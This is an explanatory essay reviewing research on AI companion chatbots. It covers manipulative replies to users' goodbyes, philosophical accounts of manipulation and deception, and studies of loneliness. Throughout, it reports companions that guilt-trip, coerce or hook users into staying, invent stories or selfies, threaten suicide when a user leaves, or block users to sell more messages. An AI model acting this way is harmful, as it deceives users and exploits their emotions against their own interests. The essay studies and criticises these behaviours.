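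People also wrote shorter messages after a hook, about five words each compared with about ten after the other tactics. Many asked what Jessie wanted to say. A hook more or less requires that reply, because Jessie doesn't reveal the "one more thing" until the user answers. That reply accounts for one of the extra messages, and the rest came from the conversation that followed.

The neutral farewell probably makes the tactics look a little stronger than they are. Jessie wished people a calm and peaceful day, which ends a conversation, while each manipulative line gave them something to answer. A friendly question such as "Anything nice planned for tonight?" would also have invited a reply. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the effect came from emotional pressure and how much from having something to answer.

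The goodbyes were also artificial. Participants said goodbye because a timer prompted them, so they weren't forcing themselves to leave a chat they wanted to continue, and they had no other commitment to get to. But they were doing a paid task and had good reason to finish it. The researchers paid a small bonus for each extra minute but didn't mention it beforehand. The ten-minute limit would have cut off very long stays, but the averages were under two minutes, so few people can have reached it.

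### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing the chat. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which checks whether a reply increased a particular feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly also stayed longer.

Curiosity helped explain why the FOMO hook led people to send more messages, write more words and stay longer. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not the extra time, perhaps because angry people replied quickly and then left. When Jessie claimed to need the user, the effect through curiosity was negative, possibly because people found the neediness off-putting and lost interest in what came next.

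Enjoyment explained none of the effects in the mediation analysis. That analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. A second experiment supports the finding about enjoyment better. In it, a FOMO hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but left expected enjoyment at about 57. People weren't miserable, but they stayed out of curiosity rather than because they expected to enjoy themselves more.

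Guilt didn't explain the results either, which is less surprising because the researchers had doubted that people would feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier. A needy reply might work much better on Denise after fourteen months with Callum, but we can't tell from this experiment.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. Of these people, 43 percent answered politely, 31 percent continued out of curiosity and 15 percent reacted negatively. (A person could fall into more than one group.) Even when Jessie's message described grabbing the person by the arm, 44 percent were polite, and one suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST". Another person told Jessie that the chatbot was about to stop existing, adding "lol", while someone else offered comfort in response to a message about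 the fear of being left alone again.

Politeness was the most common reaction, but the questionnaire didn't cover it, so nobody has tested how much of the extra engagement it explains. It may explain a good deal, since three-quarters of the people in these conversations repeated that they were leaving. Much of the engagement measured in the experiment was people saying goodbye a second time, as they would if a person asked where they were going.

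The second experiment, in June 2025, had 1,160 participants, recruited to match the US population, and tested only the FOMO hook, against a neutral farewell. Half of the participants talked to the companion for 5 minutes before saying goodbye and half for 15. The hook worked again, equally well in both groups. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that this means nobody should feel immune.

That warning is fair for hooks, because people can be curious about what a stranger has to say. But the 5-minute and 15-minute conversations were both first meetings, and the researchers didn't repeat the comparison with needy or coercive replies, whose effect seems more likely to depend on the relationship.

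### Why people don't mind FOMO hooks

The third experiment examined how these replies might harm a company. The researchers asked 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app from an invented company, Companiona. Each person read one goodbye and the app's reply, then rated several reactions from 0 to 100.

| Reply shown | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it to others | Company deserves to be sued |
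|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| FOMO hook | 43 | 36 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Pressure to respond | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 | 37 |

Needy and coercive replies made people much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The FOMO hook, which had kept people talking longest in the first experiment, did not detectably increase either inclination.

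Participants held a reply against the company mainly when they saw it as manipulative. They rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply but didn't hold it against the company, probably because a hook sounds like an offer. A user who gives in to a demand like "I need you" knows why, while a user who asks to hear one more thing has apparently chosen to and has lost only a minute.

A considerate friend might say the same words, but the friend would already have something to tell. A language model writes one reply at a time, so when Callum mentions a funny story, there is usually no story until Denise asks for it and the model makes one up. The same goes for the selfie that one companion in the audit said it had taken that day.

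People may not keep tolerating hooks. These participants saw one hook from an app they had never used, while a real user might see one every night for a month. The hook might also have looked worse next to a warmer goodbye, since the neutral reply was rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now") and people shown it were already fairly inclined to quit.

The talk abstract from Harvard VPAL adds a finding that the 2025 paper doesn't contain, which is that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. That would make awareness a useful defence, though not for everyone. In interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), most people who recognised a chatbot's manipulative behaviour rejected it, but a smaller group accepted it because they liked the comfort or convenience.

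De Freitas draws a lesson for regulators from this. He told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that consumers may abandon an app if they notice it manipulating them, but they can't do so when they don't notice. A company that tracks both chat time and complaints could drop the needy replies and keep the hooks, even if nobody there thought of the hooks as manipulation.

### Did the companies intend it?

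De Freitas and colleagues call manipulative farewells part of the apps' default behaviour because the farewells appeared after only four exchanges. That timing does not establish their cause. As with a companion's neediness, the cause could be the developers' instructions, training for engagement or an unplanned side effect of training, and the researchers do not settle which.

The mix of tactics gives some reason to doubt that companies planned it carefully. A company that had tested these replies on its users would presumably favour FOMO hooks, which worked best and annoyed people least. But hooks made up only 16 percent of the manipulative replies, or about 6 percent of all replies from the five apps. Needy replies were more common, although in the experiments they kept people for the shortest time and made them want to quit. Replika's reliance on subscriptions is another reason for doubt,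 since an annoyed subscriber may cancel.

This argument assumes that long-term users react as strangers do. If needy replies hold on to devoted users, a company might have found that out and kept them on purpose. Internal test results and the instructions given to the models could settle the matter, but an audit of replies can't. (Whether a reply can be manipulative when nobody intended it is a separate question.)

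### Goodbyes in real relationships

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats.

Some replies to everyday goodbyes were mild. When one man left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear about it that night. It didn't try to keep him from leaving, but it implied that he would be back that evening. The six tactics don't cover this kind of reply, and it isn't obvious that they should, since a loving partner might well say the same.

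Final goodbyes were harder. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. Another tried to break up with a possessive chatbot boyfriend on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat still frightened her, and she is now wary of trying another AI relationship.

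That chatbot was a user's creation, based on a character with a mental illness from a book she hadn't read, so its threat may have come from the character's description rather than the company's intentions. The threat still reached her through the company's product, and Chen and Hiniker recommend safeguards against such replies. The milder replies in the Harvard experiment could bring back similar memories. One participant wrote on Reddit that Jessie's farewell reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

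Chen and Hiniker also found that the pressure to stay began well before a user said goodbye. Companions ended nearly every message with another question, so the conversation never reached a natural stopping point. One woman's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and she used up her free daily messages trying to win him back, then had to pay for more. The researchers call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning interface features that serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships.

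They conclude that companions "are designed to" hold on to users, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that companions sometimes do. The paywall suggests intent, but interviews with users can't establish what designers intended. The study also can't show how common this behavior is, because it relied on 16 volunteers, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships.

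An audit covering months of conversation could help establish how often apps respond manipulatively to goodbyes, and there is reason to think its results would differ from those of the four-message audit. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika respond to vulnerable users. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions, and it increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere. Chu and colleagues didn't study goodbyes, but they argue that shallow audits miss such patterns. The rates De Freitas and colleagues measured could therefore be too high or too low for someone in Denise's position.

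These studies all cover what the chatbot writes, but a company can also delay people through the interface. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined every feature of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, including the steps for cancelling a subscription, and found substantial dark patterns in all five. On HiWaifu, a pop-up suggested similar characters every time the user closed a chat, whether or not they had said goodbye. It could therefore also reach people who leave without saying goodbye, as users did in about seven out of eight of the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues searched.

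## When does emotional influence by a chatbot count as manipulation?

In their Harvard audit, De Freitas and colleagues counted a chatbot's reply to a goodbye as manipulative if it used one of six tactics. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and some of the replies counted in the audit would not be manipulative under some of their definitions.

Suppose Denise tells Callum, a companion chatbot, that her break is over. Callum might reply with a plea ("I exist solely for you"), a hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), or a warm goodbye ("I enjoyed talking with you").

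*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) describes the usual contrast between manipulation and both rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable choice. None of Callum's replies is coercive, since Denise can close the app, and none is much of an argument. Definitions of manipulation differ over which influences between persuasion and coercion are manipulative.

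### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". The target either doesn't notice the influence or misunderstands it, because the influencer has undermined an assumption that people can normally rely on. For example, smokers can guess roughly why cigarette packets carry graphic warnings, but the same warnings would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require them in the hope that smokers would turn to drink.

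Open pressure doesn't count as manipulation. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app sometimes asked whether they were sure and told them that demand was high. Companion apps do something very similar when users say goodbye. Susser and colleagues judge that Uber's message wasn't manipulative, because drivers could see its purpose and Uber hadn't tailored it much to individuals. They would worry more if Uber secretly timed the messages for when a driver's bills were due.

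By this reasoning, the plea isn't manipulative if Denise understands that the company wants her to stay, but it may be if she thinks only Callum does. The hook fits the definition better, because she can't know there is no "one more thing" until she asks for it. The warm goodbye doesn't ask her for anything. A companion app is also better placed than Uber to target people. Callum's notes include the row with her sister, so the app could time "at least I always answer" for a night when her sister hasn't rung.

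Guilt trips are the main difficulty for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because they are often obvious and most people still call them manipulative. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the case of Janice, who cancels a trip to New York after her father keeps telling her how sick with fear her parents will be. Susser and colleagues reply that people who recognise a guilt trip either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it and have acted on a bad reason. This reply preserves the definition by no longer counting recognised guilt trips as manipulation, though they are a central example of what it was supposed to explain.

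Klenk also objects that an influence would stop being manipulative as soon as its target saw through it, so whether a car salesman had manipulated a customer would depend on how alert the customer was. Susser and colleagues can partly avoid this objection because they separately define manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Under that definition, a hook could still be a manipulative practice on a night when Denise sees through it.

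### Bypassing reason

An older idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Read literally, this definition would cover subliminal advertising and hypnosis, if they worked as well as people imagine, and very little else. None of Callum's replies would count, because Denise reads the plea, thinks about it and decides. If the definition instead includes any influence that works by something other than reasons, it covers all of his replies, but also ordinary behavior such as dressing up for a date.

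Several philosophers have looked for a middle position. Massimo Renzo, for example, thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. The plea works this way. If someone will suffer when Denise leaves, that is a real reason to stay, and a kind person is especially likely to act on it. The hook is harder to judge, because Denise has a good reason to get back to the switchboard, but wanting to hear a funny story is also a reason. Theories of this kind still need an account of which reasons matter.

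### Inducing faulty mental states

Robert Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulating people as trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. For example, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and emotions should suit the situation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent effort to clarify the concept.

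The plea is close to a textbook case of manipulation. It invites Denise to feel guilty about abandoning someone who depends on her, and if nobody depends on her, that guilt is misplaced. The hook gives her the false belief that Callum already has something to tell her. The warm goodbye would count as manipulation only if someone wanted her to believe that Callum had enjoyed the conversation while thinking that this was false.

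Noggle's account does not easily cover tactics that wear people down. A teenager who nags for a phone needn't give the parent any false beliefs or misplaced emotions. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader account, in which manipulation means inducing any kind of mistake, including giving in against one's better judgment. But a parent who gives in may not be making a mistake, because they might sensibly decide that a phone is better than another month of nagging.

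Susser and colleagues point out that people can also be manipulated into better decisions. In their example, friends secretly plan to stop someone drinking by posting true articles about the calories in alcohol. The person ends up with accurate beliefs and a sensible plan for the evening, but would probably still feel manipulated if they found out what their friends had done.

### Carelessness about reasons

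Klenk thinks whether influence is manipulative depends on how the influencer chooses a method. On his view, people manipulate others when they try to get them to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reason to do so. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he renames this carelessness "indifference", because manipulators may plan everything else very carefully.

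The same words can therefore be manipulative in one app and not in another. If an app uses hooks only for things like reminding Denise that her prescription is ready, they give her a reason to stay for ten seconds. If the company instead kept a hook because tests showed that it lengthened conversations, the hook is manipulative. A warm goodbye is also manipulative if the company kept it only because people who read it came back sooner.

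The weakness of this account is that it covers so much. Klenk accepts that it counts much ordinary selling as manipulation, as well as parents getting small children to do things without explaining why. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, but he also acknowledges a risk of labelling too many generative AI systems manipulative. If a parent's bedtime game and a chatbot's threat to kill itself both count as manipulation, calling something manipulative doesn't settle most of the ethical questions.

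The table assumes that someone is responsible for the reply.

| Account | Plea | Hook | Warm goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not if Denise sees whose interest it serves | Yes, if there is nothing to tell | Usually not |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No |
| Bypassing reason, taken loosely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty mental states | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced | Yes, if there is nothing to tell | Only if meant to mislead |
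| Carelessness | Depends why the app uses it | Depends why the app uses it | Depends why the app uses it |

The hook is at least as manipulative as the plea, although people in the Harvard experiments objected to it much less. They complained mostly about pressure, and some philosophers do count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation.

Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work. He thinks an influence can be more or less like clear cases of manipulation, depending on features such as whether it is hidden, exploits a vulnerability or has effects the target doesn't want. This approach is probably good enough for a company deciding what to filter. The plea and the hook both have several of these features, while an ordinary warm goodbye has almost none.

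### Who is the manipulator?

Susser and colleagues think manipulation must be intentional, and Noggle's 1996 definition depends on what someone is trying to do. A language model may have no such intentions. If so, under these definitions, any manipulator would have to be someone else.

Sometimes there is an obvious candidate for the manipulator. If a company secretly instructs every persona to discourage users from leaving, it is manipulating Denise through Callum, much as it could by giving a call-centre worker a script. Someone who writes a possessive character for a public catalogue is a less convincing candidate, because they probably wanted an exciting story and don't know who is reading it or when that person has to be at work.

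It is hard to say whether a chatbot is manipulative when its behavior results from training and nobody intended it. Suppose a company rewards a model for longer conversations and the model learns to plead with users to stay, though nobody wrote the pleas or asked for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible responses. Philosophers could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that no manipulation has taken place. They could also say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

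Klenk's account of manipulation uses a system's function in place of intention. A recommender system's function is to keep people engaged, whatever its designers had in mind, and it manipulates people if the aim of showing them reasons doesn't explain its choices. A companion model tuned for long conversations could manipulate Denise in the same way.

This helps to classify the plea, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. Marcia Baron's work on human manipulators is more useful here. She argues that people who are reckless about how they try to get their way can manipulate others without intending to mislead them, or even realising what they are doing.

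Optimising for engagement is reckless when a company has reason to expect that the model will learn to plead and doesn't check. It isn't reckless in itself, since a company can also lengthen conversations by making Callum funnier. But companion companies have had reason to expect pleading since the Harvard experiments appeared in 2025, and they could check fairly cheaply by running a similar audit on their own apps.

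A company that optimised for engagement would still have a good defence if it had looked for pleas and trained them out but missed a few. Leaving the pleas in after users complained would be hard to defend, even if the company had never measured engagement.

At first, nobody may be to blame. A model might learn to plead from its training data and do so in its first week, before anyone could reasonably have noticed. The effect on Denise would be the same, but the company would become responsible only after it had a fair chance to find out.

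### Are claims of feeling deceptive?

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds of deception by robots, which also apply to chatbots. External state deception misrepresents the outside world, as when a companion mentions a selfie that doesn't exist. Superficial state deception suggests that the machine has a feeling or ability that it lacks. Hidden state deception conceals something the machine does have, as when a robot turns its eyes away from someone but keeps filming them with a concealed camera.

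If Callum feels nothing, the plea and the warm goodbye both look like superficial state deception. Sherry Turkle argues that such displays trick people into seeing a mutual relationship where there is none, and writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel disagree. They think emotional signals help two parties coordinate their behaviour, so their truth depends on how well they do that, not on whether they match an inner state. Danaher, drawing on a theory that gives priority to outward behaviour, also thinks superficial state deception is usually not worrying.

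This defence is plausible for the warm goodbye, which ends the conversation kindly and gets Denise back to work, but weaker for the plea. The model behind Callum also answers other customers, so it doesn't exist solely for Denise. The persona might be hers alone, but it consists of a written description and some notes, which don't need her to stay.

Claims about enjoyment are harder to assess, because nobody knows for certain whether models have inner states. Freire and colleagues recommend considering each capacity separately. A model can have goals or memory in a functional sense, but this wouldn't show that it is conscious. So "I enjoyed talking with you" can't simply be called a lie. But the company doesn't know that it's true either, and the model might well produce the same sentence after a dull conversation.

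Danaher discusses an account by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell that counts reckless disregard for the truth as deception when it breaks the norms of the conversation and serves an ulterior purpose. If a company uses a chatbot's claim of need to keep a subscriber, the claim could therefore be deceptive even if it happened to be true. If the claim were true, the company would have built something that suffers when users end a conversation, which would be a worse problem than the deception.

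Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and calls it a form of betrayal. In a companion app, what is hidden can be an instruction rather than a feeling. Callum might tell Denise to get some rest while the model is under instructions to keep her talking. She knows that Callum is software, so she may not take the concern literally, but that doesn't help her find out about the instructions. Danaher thinks a robot's deception will often serve its makers' goals.

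### What do users agree to?

Denise downloaded the app, chose the name Callum and knows that he is a chatbot. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions that technology creates to stage magic and performance. People who buy tickets to a magic show can't complain that the magician tricked them, and it might be just as odd for Denise to complain that Callum claims to miss her.

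Human partners also plead with each other to stay. Sarah Buss argues that romantic love often involves behaviour that could fairly be called manipulative, and that people who value their autonomy wouldn't necessarily reject it. If a user likes a companion that acts sad when they leave, stopping them from having one seems paternalistic. A broad rule against emotional language could also remove the warmth that many users came for.

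That is a good argument against banning warmth, but it doesn't show that companions must be free to resist a goodbye, because Callum can be as affectionate as Denise likes and still accept her goodbye.

The comparison with human partners is weaker than it looks. A boyfriend who asks Denise to stay for five more minutes is usually being truthful about what he wants, and he has to live with her if she loses her job. He also can't test different ways of asking on a million other people. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a particular relationship. Some pleading may be acceptable in a romance, but Denise is also the company's customer, and customers don't normally agree to let a company use their guilt to keep them from leaving.

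A user who agrees to role-play consents to what happens in the story. If she chooses a jealous character, she has agreed to jealousy, and if her own character storms out of a tavern, the jealous one may grab her arm. But she hasn't agreed to let the chatbot obstruct her when she wants to leave the app, just as people at a horror play have agreed to be frightened but not to have an actor block the exit when they want to go home.

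In a role-play chat, it isn't always clear whether a user is leaving the conversation or her character is leaving a scene, because she types her character's lines and her own messages into the same box. "I have to go" could be dialogue, but "I think I'll log off now", one of the goodbyes in the Harvard audit, almost certainly isn't. When the meaning is unclear, the chatbot should assume that the user is really leaving. If it guesses wrong, she only has to explain that she was speaking as her character.

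Users can also agree to more than this. If Denise writes in Callum's description that Callum should beg her to stay, she has asked for the plea, and it is hard to see whom it wrongs. She should be able to switch it off without having to argue with Callum. It also has to be her own idea, because many medical ethicists hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, and the same would apply if Callum had talked her into it. Even then, because of the ELIZA effect, knowing that Callum is fictional may protect her less than she expects. (People who think the chatbot is human haven't agreed to a fiction at all.)

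Manipulation without consent can occasionally be justified too. Most philosophers don't think it is always wrong, and a chatbot might reasonably use a hook to keep a suicidal user talking long enough to give them a helpline number. An honest request would be better if it worked just as well.

How much a manipulative goodbye reduces someone's autonomy is partly an empirical question. Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that researchers need to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy, not assume it. The Harvard experiments found only short delays in leaving, but the participants had just met the chatbot, so the results can't settle the question for someone like Denise.

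## Do companion relationships help or harm users while they last?

The case for ending a companion relationship, and how much the user loses when it ends, both depend on what the relationship was doing for the user. If Denise's companion chatbot, Callum, keeps her from ringing her friends, the company has a reason to change or withdraw it, and she may be better off a few months later. But if Callum gets her through her night shifts, she would lose something that was doing her good.

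Most studies of this question measure loneliness, which psychologists define as a gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want. Someone can therefore be lonely in a marriage or live alone without being lonely.

### Relief after a conversation

The main evidence of benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024). In April 2023 they asked people recruited online to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, with another participant, on YouTube, or doing nothing. Some of those who talked to Jessie were told it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

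| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented as AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot, believed to be a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot worked as well as a person. Their groups were too small to establish that, though the results suggest the two weren't wildly different. The researchers also excluded about half of their recruits, mostly over a comprehension question that many seem to have misread, but the results held when they included those people. A bigger reservation is that the human partner was a stranger doing a paid task, which is a low standard for human company.

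A later experiment with 1,381 people looked at why the chatbot helped. Participants all talked to GPT-4, which had one of three sets of instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points when it acted as a caring companion and by 2.1 points when it acted as a formal assistant. Loneliness didn't fall when it would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

The researchers also measured "feeling heard", the sense that a listener understands you and responds with attention, empathy and respect. The companion scored 71 out of 100 on this, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In a mediation analysis, feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage over the assistant than the chatbot's competence did, by a factor of more than two. As in the Harvard study of goodbyes, the mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment, but its result fits what users write. Among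 App Store reviews of Replika that mentioned loneliness, 22 percent also mentioned something like being listened to, compared with 6.5 percent of all its reviews.

De Freitas and colleagues also followed people for a week. Among the 314 who completed the chatbot version, loneliness averaged 36.6 before each day's conversation and 30.7 after it. Another 362 people only filled in a daily questionnaire, and they were lonelier than the chatbot users were just after chatting. But the gap between the groups didn't widen over the week. Loneliness fell from day to day even among those who only answered questions, perhaps because a daily check-in felt like someone taking an interest.

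People felt better after each conversation, but there was no clear sign that the benefit built up. The Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes the researchers as finding a reduction in "momentary feelings of loneliness", which describes the result better than the working paper's title.

### Does the relief last?

Longer trials have been less encouraging. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students paired with a person. It fell by about 2 percent with the chatbot, which was no better than the journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.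 Students sent eight to ten messages a day to either kind of partner, so effort doesn't explain the difference.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the Harvard result, because the Harvard researchers measured loneliness minutes after a conversation, while the Canadian team measured it at the end of two weeks. Ruo-Ning Li, who co-wrote the Canadian study, told 404 Media that people do feel better immediately after talking to AI. The human partners also differed. Participants in the Canadian trial talked to a fellow student, who could become a friend, while those in the Harvard trial talked to a paid stranger they would never meet again.

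*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, points out that the paired students had met briefly in person before they started texting, which is another problem with the comparison. That meeting could matter a good deal to someone new to a campus full of strangers, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot did no better than a journal.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and their place in a community. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect in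 either direction.

Participants' own impressions were more positive. The more human they thought Replika was, the more they said it had helped their relationships with family and friends, and this correlation was strong. But seeing Replika as human had no detectable correlation with their social health scores. Either people noticed improvements that the questionnaire didn't measure, or they credited a chatbot they liked with benefits it hadn't produced. The same two explanations could apply to testimonials from happy users.

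At least one longer trial did find a benefit. The review describes a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved college students' emotional and general wellbeing, compared with students who didn't get the app. That app may be better designed for the purpose, but the students who got it probably also expected to feel better, unlike those who got nothing. Guingrich and Graziano gave their comparison group a daily activity, which makes it harder to show a benefit from the chatbot. The month-long British trial of warm and cold chatbots, which also gave everyone a daily activity, likewise found no effect on loneliness or emotional health.

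### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports results for loneliness and dependence from the four-week ChatGPT trial that Shi and colleagues drew on. The trial had 981 participants and no group without a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person a conversation topic and either text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice.

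The differences they report between these conditions have changed. In the March 2025 version, voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier and slightly less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, which appears to be a later version, reports no significant effect of any condition. The assigned voice and topic therefore probably made little difference to these outcomes, although Shi and colleagues found that personal topics made people more willing to confide in AI.

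The results for amount of use were more consistent. In both versions, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, reported more problematic use, and socialised less. Press coverage concentrated on this finding, which is easy to misread as proof that heavier use caused these outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk.

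Lonely people may talk to companion chatbots for longer. Axios interviewed Sara Megan Kay, who had spent years failing to get what she needed from other people before she found Replika in 2021 and, eventually, an AI husband called Jack. A survey that first reached her in 2022 would have recorded a lonely heavy user, even though her loneliness began before she used the chatbot.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose Denise's app has 200 users. Half are isolated and would score 60 for loneliness without the app, and the other half have plenty of company and would score 30. Isolated people have more reason to use the app, so 80 of them become heavy users, compared with 20 of the others. Suppose also that heavy use lowers each person's loneliness score by 5 points, while light use has no effect.

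| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 80 people, scoring 55 | 20 people, scoring 60 |
| With plenty of company | 20 people, scoring 25 | 80 people, scoring 30 |
| Average | 49 | 36 |

Heavy users are 13 points lonelier than light users, although the app made every one of them less lonely. Researchers call this a selection effect: lonelier people use the app more. There is some evidence of this effect here. De Freitas and colleagues examined real conversations with Cleverbot and found that those in which the user expressed loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the rest.

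Because of the selection effect, comparing heavy and light users can't show whether heavy use is harmful or harmless. With different numbers, the same table could hide a harm. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Cathy Mengying Fang warned against concluding from the trial that more use necessarily does damage.

### Following users for a year

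Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether chatbot use or loneliness changes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't predict feeling less connected later.

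Dunigan Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and cautioned against calling them a spiral, since something else in people's lives could be increasing both chatbot use and loneliness. Suppose Denise's sister moves abroad in March. Denise talks to her chatbot, Callum, more in April, and by July, once she has realised that nobody is coming round on Sundays, she feels lonelier. A quarterly survey would show her chatbot use rising before her loneliness, though her sister's move caused both.

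*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a dedicated companion product, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used their chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those still using them intensively had lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between intensive use and lower wellbeing. The researchers interpreted this as displacement, meaning that time with chatbots replaces time with people.

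That's plausible, but the year of follow-up makes the study's evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't show that it had fallen. The key comparison also takes chatbot use and wellbeing from that survey, and the pattern would fit people who turned to Character.AI after their friends drifted away just as well. Use in the first survey had no clear direct link with wellbeing in the second, and the indirect link was tiny. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were also less likely to take the second survey. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but they can't rule out bias from things they didn't measure.

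### Taking the chatbot away

Random assignment avoids the selection effect if it determines whether, or how much, people use a chatbot. The trials with students and with Replika users did this by giving chatbots to people who mostly had no relationship with one. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did the opposite, taking AI away from 625 American ChatGPT users. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

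Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another), which is a small effect. They also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general wellbeing didn't change. They were still less lonely two weeks after the block ended, though only 442 people answered that survey.

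These people used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. Only about 3 percent of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, and some of them said that without it they took their questions about ordinary tasks to friends or colleagues. If Denise lost Callum, she might turn back to her sister, or she might have nobody to talk to at three in the morning. Everyone in the trial had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and people devoted to a companion would be the most likely to refuse that offer.

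The trial is still relevant to the finding about heavy users, because the benefit of stopping did not depend on how many hours a day people had used a chatbot. If time spent with a chatbot made people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may have become a bigger part of their routines.

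A company could run a better test by randomly varying how many messages companion users can send each day. It would have to compare everyone in each group, including the people who ignored the limit or moved to another app, because excluding them would reintroduce the selection effect.

### Relief now, dependence later

The optimistic and pessimistic findings could both be right. Folk compares chatbots to "social junk food", and Yutong Zhang, in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, calls AI companionship a "social snack". Loneliness is unpleasant, but it also pushes people to seek company. If Callum eases Denise's loneliness every night, she may feel better but put off ringing her sister for another week.

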